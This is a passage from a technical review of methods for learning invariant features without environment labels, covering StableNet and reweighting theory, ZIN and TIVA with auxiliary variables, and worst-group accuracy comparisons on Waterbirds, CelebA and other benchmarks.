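| PACS, balanced | 79.9 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| PACS, unbalanced | 72.9 | 72.6 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| VLCS, unbalanced | 61.5 | 61.9 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| NICO, unbalanced, contexts differ by class | 51.7 | 47.2 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| MNIST-M, 95% of each digit on its usual background | 66.1 | 71.4 | 65.1 | 75.5 |

StableNet's advantage over clustering was largest on NICO, where clustering did worse than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clustering fails when environments are numerous or not clearly distinct, and StableNet does not need to identify them. On balanced PACS, four methods that use the true environment labels scored between 80.7% and 81.7%, below StableNet. But RSC also beat them, and the four methods' scores come from separate papers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of the labels.

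In tests on NICO, a version of StableNet that removed only linear correlation did worse than the full method. Without the stored features, accuracy varied noticeably more.

### What the theory guarantees

The methods came before a general explanation of when they work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provided one in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* by treating the weighted regression as a way to select features.

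They assume covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs may change at test time but the relation of the label to the inputs may not:

P_test(X, Y) = P_test(X) · P_train(Y | X).

They also assume that every combination of feature values has a positive probability in training. Under these assumptions there is a unique minimal stable variable set, the smallest set of features S with

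E[Y | S] = E[Y | X].

In the drug example, the minimal stable variable set contains only the dose. For squared error and binary cross-entropy, a flexible enough model that uses only this set is optimal in every test environment the assumption allows.

With unlimited data and perfect weights, the weighted regression gives a coefficient of zero to any feature outside the set S. This is because the expected label depends only on S, and in the weighted data every other feature is independent of S and therefore uncorrelated with the label. The result holds even if the true relation is nonlinear.

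The guarantee for features inside the set is weaker. Each gets a nonzero coefficient under some suitable weights, but may get zero under others. For instance, a feature with a U-shaped effect can get a coefficient of zero if the weighted data are symmetric around the bottom of the U.

With limited data, the error in the coefficients has one part that shrinks as the sample grows and another that depends on how accurate the weights are. Xu and colleagues tested this with ten features, five of which affected the label. DWR and SRDO both selected the right features more often than standard selection methods. SRDO did better than DWR when the label depended on the features through a small neural network. Xu and colleagues kept each method's top five features, which helped every method to some extent because five is the correct number.

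The theory doesn't cover everything StableNet does. Xu and colleagues caution that their definition may not apply to tasks with more than two classes, such as classifying the ten digits of MNIST-M.

### When the relation to the label changes

The minimal stable variable set need not contain only invariant features. It contains whatever helps predict the label in the pooled data, given the other features. A spurious feature belongs to it whenever it adds information, and reweighting can't take that information away. If the weight depends only on the input x, it cancels from the conditional distribution:

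P_w(y | x) = w(x) P(x, y) / [ w(x) P(x) ] = P(y | x).

In the pooled Colored MNIST data, for example, shape and colour indicate the same class in 67.5% of images, so making the two features independent requires weighting these images by 0.74 and the others by 1.54. The table gives the probability that an image belongs to class 1 when its shape indicates class 1.

| Data | Colour indicates class 1 | Colour indicates class 0 |
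|---|---|---|
| Pooled training data | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Pooled training data, reweighted | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Test environment | 0.25 | 0.96 |

A linear regression on the reweighted data still relies more on colour than on shape. If shape, colour and label are coded as −1 and 1, the coefficients are 0.29 for shape and 0.60 for colour, both before and after reweighting. The regression uses colour because colour helps predict the noisy label. The linear model is correctly specified here, so colour is not making up for a missing nonlinear term.

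The last row shows that Colored MNIST violates the covariate shift assumption, since P(y | x) changes at test time. So does the regression problem that Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce IRM. In that problem, X₂ improves the prediction even when X₁ is known, so it belongs to the minimal stable variable set of the pooled data. Weights computed from the pooled inputs give no reason to reject it.

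The impossibility result of Lin and colleagues therefore also applies to stable learning. When shape and colour disagree, stable learning would predict from colour on both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR.

Many photograph datasets are closer to covariate shift than Colored MNIST is. An observer who recognizes dogs perfectly can label a photograph of a dog in water without using the water. But StableNet relies on the network's learned features, and if those identify dogs imperfectly, the background can still help predict the label. The relation between features and labels can then change even when the relation between complete images and labels is stable, and independence weights can't correct for this.

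The published simulations test different kinds of shift. DWR's simulation selects examples by comparing V with f(S), the part of the label that the stable features determine, which leaves P(y | x) unchanged. CRLR's earlier simulation selects examples by whether the noisy features equal the label, so those features can carry extra information about the label. CRLR's errors still varied less across test sets than those of logistic regression, but Xu and colleagues' theory doesn't explain that result.

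### Variance and the choice of features

Even under covariate shift, reweighting samples to make features independent reduces the effective sample size, and the loss grows quickly as the correlation strengthens. If two binary features are each present in half the samples and agree with probability a, the effective sample size after reweighting is 4a(1 − a) times the original.

| Agreement | Weight of agreeing pairs | Weight of disagreeing pairs | Effective sample size |
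|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 95% | 0.526 | 10 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.505 | 50 | 4% |

The method fails at 100% agreement because there are no disagreeing examples to weight. Xu and colleagues rule this case out with their positive-probability assumption.

The loss of effective sample size also compounds across features. Suppose a dataset has 20 binary features in ten unrelated pairs, and each pair agrees 80% of the time. Reweighting to make all the features independent would reduce the effective sample size to 0.64¹⁰, or about 1.2%, of the original, so 2,000 examples would give the precision of about 23.

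Methods limit this by leaving some dependence between features so that the weights are less extreme, and the benefit then shrinks as features are added. The table shows results for DWR with 2,000 examples and a slightly weaker spurious correlation than before.

| Features | Error in the coefficients of V: OLS | Error in the coefficients of V: DWR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.243 | 0.052 | 79% |
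| 20 | 0.426 | 0.260 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 8% |

With 40 features, DWR still cut the variation in test error across environments by almost half, from 0.138 to 0.073. But StableNet's standard network, ResNet-18, has 512 features in its last hidden layer, which form 130,816 pairs.

Most of these pairs don't need decorrelating. A dog's ears and tail often appear together, and a classifier can safely rely on both. Separating them only gives extra weight to photographs in which one is hidden. If only one of the ten pairs in the earlier example linked an invariant feature to a spurious one, decorrelating that pair alone would keep 64% of the effective sample size instead of 1.2%. StableNet decorrelates all features because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it has no supervision to distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. Environment labels would be one source of that supervision.

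The survey of graph methods raises the same concern about the sample size being too small. It describes OOD-GNN, which decorrelates graph representations with random Fourier features, and StableGNN, which adds a regularizer meant to distinguish the causal variables. Such a regularizer must rely on an assumption about which variables are causal.

The result of reweighting also depends on which features are decorrelated. If each of a network's features mixes information about the dog and the water, making those features independent of each other doesn't generally make the dog independent of the water.

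Recent work has focused on the variance of the weights. Many different sets of weights can decorrelate the same features, and which set an algorithm finds may depend on where it starts. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) includes this starting point in its definition of a weight-learning algorithm, and proposes averaging sample weights. When several sets of weights are averaged, the E[w²] of the result is no higher than the mean E[w²] of the individual sets. However, averaging doesn't always preserve independence, because a mixture of distributions with independent features can have dependent features.

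*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) weights the training data towards a target distribution rather than towards independence, but it faces the same problem with variance. It learns a lower-dimensional representation and then computes the weights there, which makes the density ratio easier to estimate. Examples with the same representation also share one averaged weight, which removes variation that doesn't help the prediction. Across six synthetic and real datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants compared. Its strongest guarantees require a sufficient representation, one that keeps all the information in the input about the label, which in pooled Colored MNIST includes colour.

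## What side information makes invariance learnable?

A variable that comes with each example, such as its date or location, makes invariance learnable if two conditions hold. The variable must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, and the spurious correlations must change with it. Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone are not enough to learn invariance. They developed ZIN, a method that relies on these two conditions and doesn't need environment labels.

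### Learning the division from an auxiliary variable

Let Z be the auxiliary variable. ZIN trains a small neural network ρ that receives only Z and returns K probabilities, one for each environment. Two photographs with the same date and place therefore get the same probabilities, whatever they show. In EIIL, by contrast, every example has its own free probability. Both methods compute the loss in environment k, R_k, by weighting each example by its probability of belonging there. If Φ extracts features from the input and w is a classifier on those features, ZIN aims to

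minimize over w and Φ: max over ρ, w₁, …, w_K of R(w, Φ) + λ · Σₖ [ R_k(w, Φ) − R_k(w_k, Φ) ].

R is the average loss on the pooled data. Each w_k is a classifier fitted to environment k alone, using the same features. If these classifiers do better than the shared one, the features must relate to the label differently in different environments, and the penalty in brackets is positive. The network ρ is trained to find the division that makes this penalty largest, while Φ is trained to find features that keep it small under every division.

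This objective is hard to optimize, so the experiments use IRM's gradient penalty and train in two stages. In the first, the model trains as it would under ERM while ρ is trained to maximize the penalty. In the second, ρ stays fixed and the model minimizes its loss plus the penalty. The practical method is closer to EIIL than it appears from the formula, because the division depends on which features an ERM model relies on. But ρ can use only Z, and if Z meets the first condition, no function of Z can make an invariant feature look unstable, so ZIN avoids EIIL's mistake on MCOLOR.

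### The two conditions

In terms of the invariant features X_v and conditional entropy H, the conditions are:

- H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every division ρ.
- For each spurious feature X_s, some division ρ gives H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is a positive constant.

Suppose every Colored MNIST image had a date, from January to June in the first environment and from July to December in the second. Given the digit's shape, the uncertainty about the label is 0.811 bits in both halves of the year, so the date doesn't help and the first condition holds. Given only the colour, the uncertainty is 0.610 bits without the date and 0.595 with it, so the second condition holds with C = 0.014 bits.

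Dates, like environment labels, would let a learner distinguish Colored MNIST from MCOLOR, but only if the learner assumes the first condition, that the date does not affect the label directly. Without that assumption, a process in which colour and date together determine the label would fit the dated Colored MNIST images just as well.

Theorem 2 of Lin and colleagues shows that the two conditions are sufficient, under three further assumptions:

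- The model can come within ε of the lowest possible loss for any set of features.
- If a spurious feature causes a penalty, adding other features leaves at least a fraction δ of it.
- Every feature carries at least γ of information about the label that the other features lack.

If ε is small enough, the invariant features then have a lower loss than any other set of features for every λ between

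(H(Y) + δC/2) / (δC − 4ε) − 1/2 and γ/(4ε) − 1/2.

With a perfect fit (ε = 0), the lower limit is H(Y)/(δC) and there is no upper limit. In the dated example δ is about 0.86, so the theorem requires λ to be at least 81. Comparing the possible feature sets directly shows that any λ above about 24 is enough. Either way, λ has to be large, because a small change in the colour correlation must outweigh the considerable accuracy gained from colour.

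The second assumption fails if the invariant features determine the label exactly. A classifier that predicts the label perfectly from those features can also use the background without increasing its error, and the penalty stays at zero. Lin and colleagues expect this to be uncommon because most data contain some noise.

Theorem 2 covers inputs in which each column is either invariant or spurious, so a model only has to choose which columns to keep. Lin and colleagues extend it to linear mixtures of features, but the extension needs many environments. With ten inputs and a two-dimensional representation, the condition they borrow from Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than 13 environments. Lin and colleagues use two by default in their experiments. They have no guarantee for nonlinear feature extractors such as image networks, and note that this problem is open even with environment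 labels.

The conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If some division makes the invariant features look unstable (Proposition 1), or if a spurious feature looks stable under every division (Proposition 2), another set of features has a lower loss than the correct one. In the extreme case where Z reveals the label, the objective becomes (1 + λ) · H(Y | Φ(X)), and the best model uses every informative feature, as ERM does.

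### Which variables qualify

A causal graph can show whether a variable Z meets the first condition. Conditioning on the invariant features must block every path between Z and the label, a property called d-separation. The table applies this test to possible auxiliary variables for Colored MNIST, where the shape causes the label and the label causes the colour.

| Causal graph | Example of Z | Suitable? |
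|---|---|---|
| Z → colour ← label | The date, if the colouring rule changed over time | Yes |
| Z → shape → label → colour | The writer, if some people wrote mostly high digits | Yes |
| Z → label | The annotator, if some made more mistakes than others | No |
| label → Z | A tag that someone added after seeing the label | No |
| label → colour → Z | The size of the image file, if it depends on the colour | No |
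| Z unconnected | A random serial number | No |

A writer who mostly wrote high digits would change how common each label is, and therefore what a given colour implies about the label, but not what the shape means. But if one annotator mislabelled 10% of the images and another 40%, shape would match the label in 90% of the first annotator's images and 60% of the second's, so ZIN would treat shape as spurious. The serial number meets the first condition but not the second, so ZIN could not use it to identify spurious features.

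Lin and colleagues summarize the rule by saying that Z cannot be a parent or child of the label, meaning a direct cause or a direct effect. The file size is neither, but it still breaks the first condition because it is an indirect effect. This violation is hard to detect because the file size adds no information about the label once the colour is known, so colour appears invariant. Shape alone does not, but shape and colour together do. Since they predict the label better than colour alone, ZIN would keep both and learn the same model as ERM.

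This example also shows why data can't confirm the first condition. Testing it directly requires knowing the invariant features, which are what ZIN is supposed to find. An analyst could search for a set of features that makes Z uninformative about the label, and finding none would refute the condition. But in the file-size example, the search would find a set that passes this test but contains the wrong features.

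Choosing Z is therefore a form of supervision. Someone has to judge how the variable came to be connected with the label, and more pooled data will not correct a bad judgement. This can still be easier than naming the spurious feature. For example, a hospital might know that its scanners changed in March without knowing how the change affected the images. Lin and colleagues recommend using as many suitable variables as possible, since each spurious feature must vary with at least one of them. However, a single unsuitable variable can make the whole set unsuitable.

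### Simulations with time and location

In the main simulation, the invariant feature indicates the correct label with a fixed probability of 90% or 80%. For the spurious feature, this probability changes halfway through the training period, and is 99.9%, 80%, 20% or 10% in the test environments. The table shows percentage accuracy in the worst test environment. Each column heading gives the spurious feature's probability in each half of the training period, followed by the invariant feature's.

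| Method | Information about environments | 99.9% then 70%; 90% | 99.9% then 90%; 90% | 99.9% then 90%; 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 57.3 | 23.4 | 7.6 |
| EIIL | None | 16.8 | 53.8 | 59.4 |
| HRM | None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| ZIN | Time | 85.4 | 75.9 | 64.7 |
| IRM | True environments | 85.5 | 76.5 | 65.3 |

ZIN almost matches IRM in every column, even though it wasn't given the time of the change. EIIL does best when ERM's score is lowest, which is consistent with EIIL's dependence on a biased first model, because a low ERM score means that the first model relied heavily on the spurious feature. HRM apparently learned nothing useful, so its 50% score is weak evidence about how clustering compares with ZIN.

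In a second simulation, the spurious correlation depends on location instead of time. Lin and colleagues divided a square into four blocks and gave these to IRM as environments. The spurious feature was 99.9% reliable in two blocks and 70% reliable in the other two, while the invariant feature was 90% reliable. Worst-case accuracy was 87.2% for ZIN and 82.2% for IRM. ZIN merged the blocks with the same reliability, which left more data in each environment.

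When Z contained only the coordinate along which nothing changes, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 16.8%, compared with 77.2% for the relevant coordinate and 16.6% for ERM. Giving ZIN both coordinates did no harm. The number of inferred environments had little effect on the results.

These simulations are built to satisfy both conditions. Time and location have no effect on the label, and every change in the spurious correlation follows them exactly. The simulations therefore confirm that the algorithm works when its assumptions are true.

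### House prices and land cover

Lin and colleagues trained models on real data to predict the prices of houses built between 1900 and 1950, then tested them on houses built up to 2000, with the year of construction as Z. ZIN's mean squared error in the worst test period was 0.482, compared with 0.572 for HRM, 0.670 for ERM and 0.682 for IRM with each decade as an environment. Adding the year to the inputs of EIIL and HRM slightly increased their worst-case errors.

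The year a house was built can affect its price directly, which would break the first condition. But before training, Lin and colleagues normalized prices among houses built in the same year. This removes the year's effect on the average price and brings the data closer to satisfying the condition. The good result therefore depends partly on this normalization.

The other test was to classify land cover, such as grassland, from satellite measurements over time. The training locations were outside Africa and the test locations inside it.

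| Method | Accuracy outside Africa (%) | Accuracy in Africa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9 | 58.3 |
| ERM with climate data as inputs | 76.6 | 54.8 |
| EIIL | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| ZIN, Z = climate | 72.6 | 62.5 |
| ZIN, Z = latitude and longitude | 72.2 | 66.1 |

Lin and colleagues say climate gave a weaker result because it helps predict land cover, which violates their conditions. The ERM rows support this, since climate data improved accuracy outside Africa. But the same objection seems to apply to location. Latitude and longitude largely determine the climate, and are often enough on their own to tell desert from forest. Location may have worked better because it tracks other differences between regions, or because it violated the conditions less. The lead over EIIL, which had no auxiliary variable, is only 1.3 points.

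### Do smiles cause high cheekbones?

The CelebA experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the causal rule. The task was to recognize smiling faces, and in the training data most women smile and most men don't. IRM and group DRO received the gender labels. ZIN received up to seven other attributes as Z: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby. ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one attribute, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with all seven. ERM scored 47.6%, group DRO 58.1% and IRM 75.0%.

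High cheekbones are a questionable choice because CelebA's annotations describe how a face looks in a photograph, and smiling lifts the cheeks. Zhang and Sun (2018), in *Exploring Correlations for Multiple Facial Attributes Recognition through Graph Attention Network*, found that their network closely linked the two attributes. They remark that a smiling person is more likely to be seen as having high cheekbones, which may introduce noise into the labels. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) reports how other classifiers respond when a face is edited to change a smile classifier's output. With the smile classifier's own response set to 1, the cheekbone classifier's response was 0.90, while the open-mouth classifier's was only 0.33.

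Other researchers treat comparable attributes as effects of smiling. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a causal graph for CelebA in which smiling causes an open mouth. The graph in *FlexCausal* (2026) also has smiling causing narrowed eyes. By the same reasoning, visibly high cheekbones would be an effect of the label, which Lin and colleagues' rule forbids.

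One possible defence is that the label records an annotator's judgement of the photograph, not the smile itself. The shape of the mouth and cheeks would then cause both the "smiling" label and the "high cheekbones" label, and neither label would cause the other. Given the exact shape of the face, the cheekbone label would add no information about the smiling label, so the first condition could hold. This reading also fits the framework better, because Lin and colleagues define invariant features as causes of the label, and nothing visible in a photograph causes a person to smile.

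The defence is weaker in practice because the model's input is the features of a fixed, pretrained network, not the exact shape of the face. If those features describe the mouth and cheeks imperfectly, the cheekbone label still carries information about smiling, and splitting the data by that label penalizes the features that ZIN should keep.

We can't tell from the published scores how much this matters, because they are reported only by the number of attributes used. If Lin and colleagues added the attributes in the order they list them, the score rose from 47.6% to 63.5% at the step where they added high cheekbones. Running ZIN on the other six attributes would help answer the question.

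Some of the attributes may also reveal the group labels that ZIN is meant to work without. About 94% of the blond people in CelebA's training set are women, so blond hair is close to a gender label for part of the data. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues advise against using demographic information as Z, though one of the seven attributes is "young".

### TIVA and the search for independent features

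Tan and colleagues designed TIVA to remove the need to choose Z by hand. It uses ZIN's objective but gives ρ a part of the input, u(X), under the constraint that

I(u(X), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. Besides faithfulness, their guarantee requires that dividing the data by u(X) change every spurious feature's relation to the label. Random noise meets the constraint but not this requirement. When Tan and colleagues used noise in place of the time index in the first simulation, worst-case accuracy was 55.0%, slightly below ERM's 57.3%.

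TIVA has two versions. The selection version, for tables of data, trains a predictor with a gate on each column and a penalty on open gates, then reverses the gates so that ρ receives the columns the predictor didn't use. The learning version, for images and other complex inputs, encodes each input in two parts. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the input from both parts together. An opponent network is trained to predict the label from the first part, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. ρ receives the first part.

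| Method | Time simulation, first column above (%) | Time simulation, last column above (%) | CelebA, worst case (%) | House prices, worst error | Land cover, Africa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.3 | 7.6 | 47.6 | 0.670 | 58.3 |
| ZIN | 85.4 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 0.482 | 66.1 |
| TIVA, selection | 79.6 | 34.8 | 45.7 | 0.429 | 68.3 |
| TIVA, learning | 70.8 | 34.3 | 60.3 | 0.427 | 68.3 |

TIVA's best results come from datasets where the side information is among the inputs. Tan and colleagues included the time index in the simulation's inputs and the coordinates in the land cover data, and the house price data includes the year of construction. TIVA still has to find the useful column, but people had to record that column and keep it in the data. CelebA is the exception, because TIVA received only the images. There the learning version beat ERM by almost 13 points and fell 7 short of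 ZIN, while the selection version did slightly worse than ERM.

Faithfulness reconciles TIVA's guarantee with Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem, but the proof applies only when u selects existing features. In the learning version, u computes new features, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Colored MNIST shows what can go wrong when u records whether shape and colour indicate the same class. The two agree in 67.5% of the images with each label, so u is independent of the label and satisfies TIVA's constraint. Dividing the images by u gives the following environments.

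| Environment | Share of data | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree | 67.5% | 94% | 94% |
| Shape and colour disagree | 32.5% | 35% | 65% |

Shape now looks less stable than colour, although it is the invariant feature. The first condition fails because shape and u together reveal the colour. Using both shape and colour incurs no penalty, since u adds no information once both are known, so TIVA would keep both and behave like ERM. A faithful causal graph could not contain u, because u depends on colour, which is an effect of the label, yet u is independent of the label. But nothing in the training procedure prevents an encoder from learning such a feature.

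The selection version has a different weakness. A predictor may leave out a column that depends on the label because another column duplicates it. If a table contained two measurements of colour, one noisier than the other, the predictor might use only the better one. Reversing the gates would then pass the noisier measurement to ρ, and colour would appear invariant, as in the file-size case.

### Time, batches and other metadata

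Many researchers use metadata more directly than ZIN does, by treating each site or period as an environment. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* describes such environments as fixed by the design of the study. This approach works if the boundaries between environments are where the correlations change.

Time makes this difficult because it has no natural boundaries. Suppose a spurious feature's reliability rises steadily from 80% at midnight to 90% at noon, then falls back by the next midnight. Dividing the day at noon gives two environments with the same average reliability, so an invariant learner could not detect that the feature is spurious. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) proves that methods designed for separate environments can fail when environments vary continuously. One of its examples is predicting processor use in cloud computing at different times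 of day and year. Its method, CIL, uses time without dividing it and learns features such that the label is independent of time given those features. This training objective is the first condition of Lin and colleagues, with learned features in place of the true invariant ones.

Time can also violate that condition. *TIF* (2025) studies Android malware detectors and reports that the proportions of the ten largest malware families vary over time. This variation helps expose features that identify one family rather than malicious behaviour in general. But if the overall share of malware in the collection also changed from month to month, the month could help predict the label even for an app whose behaviour was well understood.

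*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes two checks on environments built from metadata or from the inputs. It uses batch numbers as environments for gas-sensor readings, and groups examples in the MetroPT-3 dataset by the main directions of variation in their inputs. The first check requires at least one input feature to share 0.05 nats of information with the environment. The second compares how much the environment reveals about the true label with how much it reveals about an ERM model's predictions. If the two amounts are nearly equal, the paper concludes that the inputs account for the link between environment and label.

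Neither check can replace the conditions of Lin and colleagues. IRM learns from the original environments of Colored MNIST, but they would fail the first check because red and green are equally common in both. Only the relation between colour and label changes, and even shape and colour together share just 0.0014 nats of information with the environment. The second check considers all the inputs, including the spurious ones, so it would accept a division by file size.

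Auxiliary labels can also supplement known environments. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) uses auxiliary labels to decide which hidden factors have a stable relation to the outcome. Its error bound has a term for mistakes at this step, separate from the errors in estimating the factors and the final predictor. The paper also finds that auxiliary labels can reduce the variance of predictions.

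A more demanding kind of side information is a causal graph with labelled variables. DEAR, a method from Shen and colleagues, learns a representation whose coordinates correspond to labelled attributes and follow a given graph. They tested it on a CelebA task in which whether the mouth was open matched the label in 80% of the training images. DEAR reached 77.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 59.1% for ERM. An ordinary network trained to predict both the attributes and the label reached 59.2%, so the attribute labels didn't help without DEAR's structure. DEAR still reached 74.0% when given only the causal order of the attributes instead of the full graph. With labels for 10% of the images, its two variants reached 70.4% and 71.4%.

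This test favoured DEAR, however. Shen and colleagues defined the target label as a fixed combination of the six attributes that DEAR had learned to represent (youth, gender, hairline, makeup, chubbiness and eye bags), so the side information specified the invariant features themselves.

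## How close do these methods come to having the true group labels?

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the best methods that use no group labels now come within a few points of group DRO with the true labels, and some match it. This doesn't hold for every method or dataset. Several methods do worse than ERM on CelebA when researchers choose their settings without group labels. The Waterbirds validation set also contains information that most real datasets would not.

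### Labels in training, in validation or nowhere

LfF, EIIL, JTT, CnC and AFR train without the group labels that group DRO needs, but their best-known results depend on group labels in validation. The strictest setting allows group labels only in the final test.

Pezeshki and colleagues collected results for the last two settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds: labels in validation | Waterbirds: no labels | CelebA: labels in validation | CelebA: no labels |
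|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 53.0 |
| EIIL | 78.7 | 64.5 | 77.8 | 41.7 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 48.3 |

Without validation labels, LfF, EIIL and JTT all did worse than ERM on CelebA, and EIIL also did worse than ERM on Waterbirds. In the same comparison, XRM with group DRO reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA without any group labels.

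The table exaggerates how much of the drop in scores comes from lacking validation labels. The scores with validation labels are from the original papers. The scores without them for JTT and LfF match those in *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark for which Yang, Zhang and colleagues reran the methods with their own tuning, so the two columns may differ in more than the labels.

In *NeuronTune*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) also tuned JTT without group labels. They chose its settings by worst-class accuracy, the validation accuracy on the class the model does worst on. JTT then reached 84.2% on Waterbirds, 2.5 points below its original score, but only 52.3% on CelebA, almost 29 points below. AFR, tuned the same way, lost 1.4 points on Waterbirds and 13.3 on CelebA.

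The composition of the validation sets probably explains the difference. In the balanced Waterbirds validation set, if a model's accuracy on waterbirds on land rises by 40 points, its accuracy on all waterbirds rises by 20. In CelebA's validation set, only 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men, so the same improvement for blond men raises accuracy on the blond class by 2.4 points, which a slight drop in accuracy on blond women could offset.

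Some methods barely need group labels in the validation set. BAM, which gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased model misclassifies, scored 89.2% on Waterbirds and 83.5% on CelebA with these labels, and 89.1% and 80.1% without them. In Pezeshki and colleagues' table of methods without group labels, XRM averaged 80.4% over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, BAM 79.8% and JTT 58.9%, although their text calls JTT the second-best method. Learning to split was also close to XRM on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but one run on Waterbirds took 20 hours, compared with 10 minutes for XRM.

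### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench, a benchmark that covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They trained over 10,000 models, trying 16 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and then repeating the best setting with three random seeds. Their main results are for the strictest setting, in which methods that normally need group labels use class labels instead.

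They separate the kinds of shift by writing the probability of a label as a product,

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y),

where x_core stands for the features that define the class and a for other attributes, such as the background. They treat the first factor as stable. The second changes when the relation between attributes and classes changes, and the third changes when the classes become more or less common.

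This gives four types of shift. To see which part of a network each type affects, Yang and colleagues balanced the data for either the final classifier or the layers that produce its features. The last two columns show the resulting change, in percentage points, in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Type of shift | Problem in the training data | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
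| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label, but won't at test time | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalization | Some attributes never occur | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The algorithms consistently improved on ERM when the main problem was spurious correlation or class imbalance, but made little difference for attribute imbalance. For attribute generalization, they tended to do worse than ERM.

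Most datasets combine several types. Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by

2·I(A; Y) / [H(A) + H(Y)],

which is 0 if attribute and label are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The group sizes in the training sets give 0.67 for Waterbirds and only 0.11 for CelebA. CelebA is still difficult because blond people make up just 15% of the data and blond men less than 1%. A method that does well on both datasets may therefore be solving two fairly different problems.

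Simple class balancing was hard to beat in the strictest setting. Averaged over the 12 datasets, ERM reached 59.9% worst-group accuracy, JTT 60.1% and LfF 52.9%. Resampling the data so that all classes were equally common gave 64.3%, and group DRO with classes as groups gave 64.5%. On CheXpert, ERM scored 41.7%, JTT 60.4% and resampling 74.3%. Some of the gains that other papers attribute to environment inference may therefore come from class balancing.

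DFR, which retrains only the last layer, had the best average, 66.2%. Without group labels, DFR can balance only the classes, and it scored 89.0% on Waterbirds and 73.7% on CelebA, compared with the 92.9% and 88.3% that Li and colleagues listed for DFR with group labels. The drop was again much smaller on Waterbirds, and its balanced validation set is a likely reason, since DFR normally retrains on validation data.

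### Choosing a model by its worst class

Yang and colleagues also tested rules that use no group labels to decide when to stop training. They compared each rule with an oracle that always picks the point with the best worst-group accuracy. On average over six datasets, stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy fell 1.8 points short of the oracle, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy fell 15.0 points short. The difference was largest on CheXpert, where the worst-class rule fell 0.4 points short and the overall-accuracy rule 30.9. On CelebA, the worst-class rule still fell 5.0 points short.

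They conclude that validation attributes may be unnecessary with a good selection rule. This seems right on average across many algorithms, but that average includes algorithms such as ERM, whose training never depended on the groups. JTT's 52.3% on CelebA shows that a method can lose far more when its settings strongly affect the rare group.

High worst-group accuracy can also come with lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision on representative datasets.

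Worst-group accuracy can rise while precision falls. CelebA's test set has 2,660 blond people and 17,302 others. Suppose one model recognizes 80% of the blond people and wrongly labels 2% of the others blond. Its precision for the blond class is 2,128 / (2,128 + 346), or 86%. A second model recognizes 92% of the blond people and wrongly labels 8% of the others blond. If these rates are the same for men and women, the second model's worst-group accuracy is 92%, up from 80%, but its precision is only 64%. In medical diagnosis, a similar change would produce many more false alarms.

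### Does XRM match the oracle?

Pezeshki and colleagues claim that XRM achieves oracle performance. They ran group DRO on seven datasets with three sources of groups: class labels alone, human labels in training and validation, and XRM's inferred environments in both. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Class labels only | Human labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
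| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| **Average** | **61.6** | **70.1** | **78.1** |
| **Average without Colored MNIST** | **70.3** | **80.1** | **79.5** |

XRM's eight-point lead over human labels comes entirely from Colored MNIST. The human labels there are the two original environments, and no mixture of them matches the test environment. A person who labelled the colours could have built much better groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.1% for group DRO on another version of Colored MNIST, apparently with groups based on colour.

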